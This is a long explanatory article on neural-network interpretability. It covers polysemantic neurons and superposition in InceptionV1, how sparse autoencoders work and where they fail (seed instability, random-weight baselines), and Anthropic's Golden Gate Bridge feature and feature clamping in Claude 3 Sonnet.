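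The curve detector 3b:379 is a precedent. Clocks dominated the photographs that activated this neuron most strongly, and someone who went by the objects in the pictures would have called it a clock detector. Cammarata similarly advises trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

The essay calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one pattern, and during training it extends to related patterns, from which it may extend to others. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper on neurons that respond to both pictures and words.

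The two explanations differ on why things share a neuron. Under superposition, they share it because they rarely occur together. Many other combinations would work almost as well, so researchers learn almost nothing from the particular one the network uses. Under recursive generalization, they share it because they are alike in some way that the earlier layers detect. Researchers can study the neurons as they are if the combinations are meaningful. Otherwise, they first have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the combined features.

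Cammarata also rejects the car circuit. Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019, and Cammarata says they never saw another of its kind and knows of no other published example. The decisive objection is that no later neuron reads the combination. In the invented case with four dog detectors, no neuron would add the four activations to recover the car. The car's influence on the dog detectors would then be ordinary composition, in which a neuron for a shape takes input from whatever has that shape. This matters because, according to Shi and colleagues, a feature in superposition is useful only to the extent that something can read its value back. But it is harder to show that nothing reads it than to find something that does, because later neurons could read it through many small weights, and even the curve detectors have small weights that nobody has explained.

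### Retrained versions of the network

Reinterpreting two old examples would reveal little about the rest of InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. Since 2014, researchers have changed image networks to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

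Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size, and reports that neurons in the smallest networks cover broader concepts rather than stranger mixtures. For example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks have several for particular kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay, because the superposition hypothesis attributes mixtures to a shortage of neurons, so one would expect the smallest networks to contain the strangest ones. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons through training, they grew into neighbouring concepts, not random ones.

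The 99–100% figure calls for some caution. The standard InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons in its last layer and 1,000 categories to tell apart, so superposition would be of little use there anyway. Also, the neurons were judged "easy to interpret" by a researcher who was looking for legible neurons.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed participants images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then asked which of two new images would excite it. Across nine vision models, neither more training data nor a larger network made the units easier to interpret, which agrees with Cammarata's claim that size is not the main factor. But none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (the original name for InceptionV1), which fits poorly with the idea that a decade of better architectures has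 made networks easier to understand. Both results could be right, since the nine models differ from InceptionV1 in far more ways than the retrained versions do. Running the same test on the retrained versions would show whether people who didn't write the labels can use them.

### Is the V shape too broad?

The new label has a weakness that the old one lacked. Cammarata found the new label by looking for what the images already known to excite the neuron had in common. Most small sets of pictures share some feature, and V shapes appear in many things, including ears, roofs, collars and the corners of tables. A good label also has to predict when the neuron doesn't respond. Suppose that 30% of photographs contain a clear V and that the neuron responds strongly to 1%. Even if every strong response involved a V, someone who used the label to predict strong responses would be right for only one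 in thirty photographs with a V.

The images that reportedly fail to activate the neuron give mixed support to the "pointed objects" label. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which describes the neuron as a detector of pointed objects, reports that it does not fire for a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. The snail's shell is round, so the label correctly excludes it. A dobermann's head is a blunt wedge, often with upright ears, so "pointed" would need a narrower meaning than usual to exclude it. The images from feature visualisation are also awkward for the label, because they contain whiskers, fur and shiny metal, none of which a plain V needs. A pair of legs can form a V, but the label would hardly lead anyone to expect legs.

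The essay itself has moved on this point. HeadTopics reports a revision of 30 October which states that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. That is a weaker claim than "it's a V-shape neuron", and the two make different predictions. So does the 2020 account:

| Image | Detects any V shape | Detects cats and cars separately | Detects cats and cars that form a V |
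|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn V, with no object | Strong | None | None |
| Corner of a pool table | Strong | None | None |
| Round-faced cat | None | Strong | None |
| Flat-fronted van, seen head-on | None | Strong | None |
| Cat with a pointed face | Strong | Strong | Strong |

If the neuron responds strongly to pool tables and bullet trains, that is evidence against both of the narrower descriptions. Weak responses would fit almost any description, since neurons deep in a network respond weakly to many things. The correct description may fall between the columns, with the neuron responding to a V on its own and more strongly when fur or headlights surround it.

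Researchers could settle much of this with the methods that worked for curves. They would draw Vs with different opening angles, rotations, colours and textures, and add pictures of round-faced cats and flat-fronted vans. Before recording the activations, they would write down what they expect to see under each description. They would also test whether a label is accurate, and not just plausible, by having people use it to predict the neuron's response to photographs drawn from every level of activation.

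That experiment would show what the neuron responds to, but not why it responds to both cats and cars. To find out, the researchers could train the same architecture many times from different random starting weights. If the network assigns unrelated things to one neuron because they rarely appear in the same photograph, cat faces should share a neuron with car fronts in one run, and with teapots or bridges in another. If it groups them by shape, the same partners should recur. Recurring partners would not quite prove grouping by shape, because some pairs may be especially unlikely to appear together, so the researchers should also check how often each pair does.

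The wiring offers another test. *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024) splits polysemantic vision neurons according to which earlier neurons drive them on each image. Applied to 4e:55, this method would show whether cat faces and car fronts excite it through the same inputs, such as detectors for converging edges, or through two unrelated groups of inputs. Separate groups would not be enough to show that the neuron is polysemantic, since the dog-head neurons also receive input from two pathways and nobody calls them polysemantic. One would also have to look at the later layers. If they use the activation of 4e:55 in the same way whether a cat or a car caused it, the neuron has one role in the network. If they need input from other neurons to distinguish the two, the 2020 reading looks better.

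Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly concede this in Goodfire's own companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They write that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

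### Superposition elsewhere

If 4e:55 turns out to be a clean V detector, the superposition hypothesis would lose one example but keep its main support. Even within InceptionV1, Gorton found curve features at orientations that no neuron specialises in, although these could be intermediate values of one continuous quantity.

The evidence from language models is stronger. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens with a few thousand numbers. The researchers found that the models represent all their tokens, with overlaps that shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the model. The models don't neglect the less common tokens, as the toy model does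 when features are rarely absent. In the researchers' simplified model, doubling the width roughly halves the error that the overlaps cause. The error of the real models fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. These measurements concern directions, so they don't depend on what any single neuron in an image network detects.

Legible neurons and superposition can also coexist. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, all of which add their output to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers per token. That is 192 neurons for each number. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, their output directions would overlap, and later layers would still have to tell them apart. Understanding a language model's neurons therefore means finding out both what makes a neuron fire and what its output does once it is combined with everything else in the stream. Shone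 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

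## Features extracted from a one-layer text model

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find curve features that no single neuron carries, grew out of research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of basic patterns whose weighted sums could rebuild small patches of natural photographs. They required that only a few patterns have a sizeable weight in any one patch, which makes the list of weights a sparse code. Most of the resulting patterns were small edge-like filters at various angles, although the procedure did not specify edges. An edge that crosses a patch changes dozens of pixels together, and one or two edge patterns can describe the change. The patterns also resembled the stimuli that excite cells in the visual cortex. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*,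 count this result among the foundations of computational neuroscience.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a sparse code for a network's activations rather than for pixels. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to a small language model. Lee Sharkey's group had already tried the method on a one-layer model, and Hoagy Cunningham's group was working on a six-layer one at the same time.

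### The model and its activations

The Anthropic model is a one-layer transformer. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to 512 neurons, each with a threshold at zero. The model learned from 100 billion tokens of the Pile, an open collection of text. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues chose a single layer partly because almost nothing happens between the neurons and the output, so they could calculate almost directly how a feature changes the next-token prediction.

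The team first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four contexts are equally common, each has its own next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for the first context, the model predicts that case perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other cases. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two of the contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though nothing overlaps in this model, so the team decided to separate the features after training.

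The researchers ran the model on 40 million passages and recorded the vector of 512 activations at 250 tokens in each. They shuffled these vectors and trained the autoencoders on about eight billion of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns a list of activations x into a longer list f, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x′ = W_d f + b

loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

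In the run the team studied most closely, f has 4,096 entries, eight for every neuron. The first line, the encoder, subtracts a fixed list b, which represents a typical activation, and then computes each entry of f with its own weights (a row of Wₑ) and its own constant from c. Each unit is thus a detector like the simple one for vertical edges, but its inputs are neurons and its weights are learned. The second line, the decoder, adds up the columns of W_d, each of which is the direction of one SAE feature, in proportion to the activations in f.

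The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, which pushes most of the activations to zero. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the activations tiny and the directions very long, which would avoid the penalty without making the code sparser.

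A made-up example with two neurons and three SAE features shows the calculation. The encoder weights equal the directions, each encoder constant is −0.5, λ is 1, and b is (1, 2). The neurons' activations are (4, 6), so the encoder receives (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (−1, 0) |
| Weighted sum | 5 | 0 | −3 |
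| With the constant added | 4.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Activation | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder computes 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6) and adds (1, 2), which gives (3.7, 5.6). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a loss of 4.75.

Three directions are more than are needed to reach every point in a plane, so many combinations of activations rebuild the input perfectly. Two examples are 5, 0 and 0, and 5.6, 0.8 and 1. The penalty is 5 for the first and 7.4 for the second, so the loss is lower for the explanation with one active feature. The penalty also makes the activations slightly too small after training, because reducing the first activation from 5 to 4.5 lowers the loss from 5 to 4.75, even though the input is no longer rebuilt exactly.

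Some units stop responding to any input during training. The team periodically reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 units never fired across 100 million tokens, and 292 more fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their later analyses.

### The Arabic-script feature

One SAE feature responds to Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. It is easy to test because Arabic characters have known ranges of character codes, so a program can label any amount of text without a human judge. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their detailed examples for being easy to analyse, much as the researchers who studied curve detectors chose a feature that a program could draw.

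The feature fires mostly, but not only, on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature barely fires to 98% where its activation is above 5. As with the curve detectors, the team weighted each response by its size and found that most of the feature's total output came from Arabic script. The weak responses to other text may mean that the learned direction is slightly inaccurate.

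The feature does not fire on all Arabic text, because the autoencoder uses several features to detect it. In a random sample, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different feature fired on all five. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature responds only to the second, while another feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the program's label was 0.74.

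An autoencoder learns from activations alone, so its features could reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. In a model this small, the researchers could test directly whether the model uses the feature by checking its effect on the output, which had played no part in training the autoencoder. The feature's direction raises the scores of a distinct group of possible next tokens, which are Arabic characters and pieces of them. When the team subtracted the feature's contribution, the model predicted Arabic text less well, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation that other scripts share. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model generated text that matched the feature's label.

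Finally, the researchers checked whether the autoencoder had merely found a single neuron that already detected Arabic. They looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20, with one Arabic example, eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest of these are negative. The neuron whose activation follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Superposition predicts this kind of combination because different languages rarely appear in the same sentence.

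As a further check, the team trained an autoencoder on a second transformer with the same design and data but different random starting weights. It also produced an Arabic-script feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

### Ratings of the other features

To judge features that no program can label, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation and gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific description that fitted both the inputs and the effect on the next token. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis. The rater was an author and the sample was small, but neither easily explains such a wide gap.

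An automated test gave a smaller gap between features and neurons. Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used it to predict which next tokens that feature or neuron would promote. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers tested separately how much of the layer the features cover by replacing the neurons' activations with the rebuilt ones. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With a dictionary (an SAE's set of directions) of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The team considers these percentages too generous because they are measured against a model with the layer removed. A new transformer trained with far fewer neurons can produce similar figures.

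### Feature splitting

When Bricken's team trained larger dictionaries on the same activations, single features broke up into several more specific ones, which they call feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a code that writes computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 units had one feature that responded to all base64 text. The one with 4,096 units had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

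Two of the three base64 features were easy to tell apart, since one responds mostly to letters and the other to digits. This distinction helps the model because the token after a single digit is unlikely to start with another digit, which would have been part of the same token. The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. It responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

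Other features may not be units that the model itself uses. One larger dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Perhaps the model does treat these separately, since the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text are fairly predictable. But the sparsity penalty would produce such features even if it did not. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two SAE features, one for each direction, can reconstruct the model's activation with a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41. The researchers suspect that both explanations are partly right.

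*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that there is an ideal set of very specific features, many of them close together, and that a small dictionary summarises this set. It also raises the possibility that some features are continuous curves or surfaces, which an autoencoder could keep dividing forever. In that case, as perhaps with Gorton's curve features, the layer would have no definite number of features.

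### Changes to the method

Later versions of the SAE mostly change how it enforces sparsity. They correct the shrinkage in the worked example. Another problem is that the constant λ controls the number of active features only indirectly. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. With k = 1 and no constants, the example gives activations of 5, 0 and 0 and rebuilds the input exactly.

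TopK also has a flaw, because it gives a full stop as many active features as a difficult technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

JumpReLU corrects the shrinkage differently, by giving each unit a learned threshold. The unit outputs zero below the threshold and the full value above it. An ordinary ReLU unit can ignore weak signals only if its constant is negative, and that constant also reduces every strong signal. For example, a constant of −0.5 removes a stray 0.3 but also reduces a real signal of 5 to 4.5. With a threshold of 0.5, a JumpReLU unit removes the 0.3 and leaves the 5 unchanged.

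Neither change prevents a fault called absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the standard example, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". For the same reason that training favours "the in physics", the "lion" direction can include the part that means "starts with L". The general feature then doesn't activate on "lion", and anyone who relies on its label will be wrong about that word. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, are designed to address this. During training, a small first group of units has to rebuild the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group is too small to have a unit for every word, so its general feature has to respond to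 "lion" as well.

These changes do not guarantee that an autoencoder finds the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the same number of units as there were directions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although their explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, was about 0.67. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them common features, while the explained variance was 0.71 for all four. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when nearly all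 its directions are wrong. The test could not show Matryoshka's advantage, because the artificial features were independent and so included no pairs of general and specific features.

### Random weights

One objection to SAEs is that their features look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and a test measured how well the description picked out the tokens on which the feature fires. In many settings, the descriptions scored similarly for the trained and random models, especially among the larger models.

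In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one SAE feature fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training devices or Asics shoes. A random network still gives each token its own fixed list of numbers, and an autoencoder can recover the token from that list. The feature is easy to describe but contains nothing the network learned. When the researchers removed this regularity by replacing each occurrence of a token with fresh random numbers, the scores fell to near chance.

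In 2023, Bricken's team shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. Human raters favoured the real model, but the shuffled model's features had a higher median score on the automated test of activations, because more of them responded to a single token. Heap's group cites this work as one where automated scores separated the two models, but the results in the 2023 paper's appendix are less favourable. Tests of the features' effect on the next token did separate them, because Claude's guesses for the shuffled model were at chance.

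Heap and colleagues offer a better measure, which is how widely each SAE feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows from early to late layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random models it stays low. They claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

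Korznikov and colleagues made a related objection in 2026. They left the language model unchanged and kept parts of the autoencoder random. These handicapped versions had an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones, but most of the close matches come from a version whose directions could move during training as long as their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction can meet that limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with something new, whereas two random directions in this model, with 2,304 numbers per token, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Versions whose directions could not move at all had an explained variance of 0.58, against 0.85 for a normal autoencoder, and scored 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74 on a test of editing single facts. But they matched the normal version, at 0.70, when the task was to find one SAE feature that identifies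 a concept such as the language of a text. With over 70,000 random directions to choose from, one will often identify the concept well enough, so good performance on that test is weak evidence about what an autoencoder has learned.

### Different seeds

The second objection is that the features depend on chance. An autoencoder starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one with a partner in the other, and counted the two as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 both between their encoder weights and between their directions. For a dictionary of 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared. For a smaller dictionary on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and after nine seeds, about 35% of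 the features in a typical run still appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was unrelated. So a single run misses meaningful features, and a feature's absence from a dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

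This seems to contradict the Anthropic result, in which features from two separately trained transformers matched well, with a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The tests differ, though, because Bricken's team compared when features fire, not which way they point, and let several features share a partner. Their dictionary was also smaller and used the older sparsity penalty, and both make runs agree more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAE variants on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

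| Variant | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The newer variants reconstruct the activations better, but their features depend more on the random seed. Longer training reduced this dependence only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

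The unstable features are numerous but matter less than the stable ones. They fire less than half as often, and their descriptions tend to mention fragments of spelling. Removing stable features made the reconstruction and the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones had little effect.

Gerasimov's group also found that individual unstable directions change from run to run, but together occupy much the same region of activation space. To show how this could happen, the group built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Different runs almost always recovered the 80, but recovered the 20 only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well. If this is what happens in language models, different runs find the same plane but divide it into different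 directions. The researchers say they have not shown this for every unstable feature.

Their method also answers part of the first objection. They repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, where automated descriptions can still score well, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Comparing several runs therefore detects a failure that the description scores miss, although it takes far more computing.

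A check that needs less compute may be possible. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in two others. With 64 active features per token on Pythia 70M, 64% of features reappeared. With 128 it was 56%, and with 256 only 3%, partly because most units in that dictionary hardly ever fired. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be the reliable ones. A classifier using this and five other measurements scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably raised the agreement between them.

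How much the seed matters depends on how a study uses the autoencoder. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAEs to map a language model's activations as a whole. Its experiments gave nearly identical results with three different seeds, even though the individual features differed. The seed matters more in studies that switch off single features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on two image networks by removing an SAE feature and, separately, its closest match from another training run. Li counted the removals as equivalent if the difference between their effects on the network's output was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions. Two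 features can point the same way and still fire on different parts of an image, so similar directions don't guarantee similar effects.

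## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken's team had shown that sparse autoencoders work on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A major concern was that the method would not scale to the models people actually use. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, released in March 2024. One of the model's features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. When the researchers set this feature far above its normal range, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

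### Three dictionaries

In the one-layer model, the autoencoder reconstructed the neurons' activations. Templeton's team instead reconstructed the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The stream contains fewer numbers than the neurons' activations, so the autoencoder takes less computation to train. The team also believes that large models often spread one feature over several layers, and that the stream combines those parts.

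The autoencoders used the older design, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and came in three sizes. The team called a unit dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Units in the dictionary | Dead units | Live units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many units as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, or fewer than one unit in 100,000 in the largest. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it.

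Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends largely on how often the concept appears in text. The researchers checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with 12 million live features has an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears slightly less than once in every 12 million tokens, and the same rule held for smaller dictionaries. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may represent the others through combinations of features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

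### What activates the bridge feature

Nearly all the texts that activate the feature most strongly refer to the bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions elsewhere activate it more weakly. A program could label Arabic script, but no simple rule picks out every passage about a bridge, so Templeton and colleagues used the language model Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). They report that Opus rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the label, and that the ratings fell as the activations weakened. Weak activations could reflect Sonnet's lower confidence that the text is about the bridge, or a topic that is only related to it. They could also come from an imperfect dictionary or from overlap between directions, as in the pentagon of the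 toy model.

These ratings show that the bridge is present when the feature fires strongly, but not that the feature fires whenever the bridge is present, which the team had no rigorous way to measure. As a basic check, they tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features.

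The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, which a detector for a particular string of letters could not do. The team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Some features respond to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature responded most strongly to a picture of the bridge, followed by features for places in San Francisco and for the city's phone numbers.

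Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" strongly activates features for the word "bridge" in many languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for "Bridge" as part of a name, and for famous landmarks. The team compared features by the cosine between their directions. The bridge feature lies close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The larger dictionaries divide this neighbourhood more finely. The smallest has one San Francisco feature there, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. The two larger dictionaries also have earthquake features nearby, which have no counterpart in the smallest.

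If a neuron in an earlier layer already detected each of these things, the autoencoder would be unnecessary. For a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, the team looked for the neuron in any earlier layer whose activation correlated most with the feature's. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less. The team then had Opus write explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use them to predict activations on text it had not seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 neurons themselves and found that they typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Heap's group later found that these prediction scores can also be high for networks with random weights, so the evidence from steering matters more.

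### Clamping

To steer the model, the team fixed the activation of one feature at a chosen value, which they call clamping. Let x be the residual stream at one token, f the feature's current activation, d its direction and c the chosen value. The autoencoder splits x into the part it can rebuild and an error, which is everything it misses. The team rebuilt x with c in place of f and then added the original error back. All the other terms cancel, so the new stream is

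x′ = x + (c − f)d

Without the error, the model would lose up to a third of the variation in its activations at every token, and any change in behaviour might come from that loss.

In the two-neuron autoencoder from the previous section, the activations were (4, 6), and Feature 1, with direction (0.6, 0.8), had an activation of 4.5. Clamping it to 10 adds 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 4.4), which gives (7.3, 10.4). Feature 2, with direction (0.8, −0.6), was inactive, so clamping it to 10 adds the full (8, −6) and gives (12, 0). Clamping therefore changes the stream less where the feature is already active, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Clamping a feature to zero ablates it, and clamping it to a negative value pushes the stream against the feature's direction.

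The team clamped the feature at every token to multiples of the highest activation it had reached on the autoencoder's training text.

| Feature | Setting | Effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times the maximum | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 times | The model mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Dialogue with an assistant | −2 times | The model answers questions more as a person would |
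| Errors in code | Large and positive | The model reports an error in correct code |
| Errors in code | Large and negative | The model predicts the output that faulty code would give without its bug |
| Features in general | Around ±100 times | Nonsense, such as one token repeated without end |

The example also suggests why extreme settings break the model. If Feature 1 never exceeds 8 in ordinary text, ten times its maximum is 80, and clamping to 80 turns (4, 6) into (49.3, 66.4). The part of the vector at right angles to the feature's direction still has a length of 0.4, but that is now 0.5% of the total length instead of 5.5%. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so a very large push shrinks everything else the model has computed. The real stream has far more dimensions than this two-neuron example and can tolerate much larger pushes, but it presumably has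 a limit for the same reason.

The researchers usually had to set a feature to values beyond those it reaches in ordinary text to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in normal text several related features are active together, as they are on the word "Bridge".

These experiments are a good test of the labels. The team chose each label from texts that activate the feature, then clamped the feature in unrelated conversations where it was inactive, and the effects matched the label. But the model is unlikely to reach ten times the feature's observed maximum activation by itself. The result shows how the bridge direction can affect later layers, but it is much weaker evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use, such as when someone asks for directions to San Francisco.

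### Features at their normal strength

Ablation measures the effect of a feature at its normal activation by switching it off. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each active feature raised the score of the right answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany's. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to find the state.

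Most of these features were not strongly active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Across this example and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was 0.12. The correlation was 0.81 for attribution, a quick estimate that multiplies each feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to that feature. A list of the most active features is therefore a poor guide to which features the model is using. The researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found only features of the input or the output, with no intermediate steps.

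### Comparisons with other ways of steering

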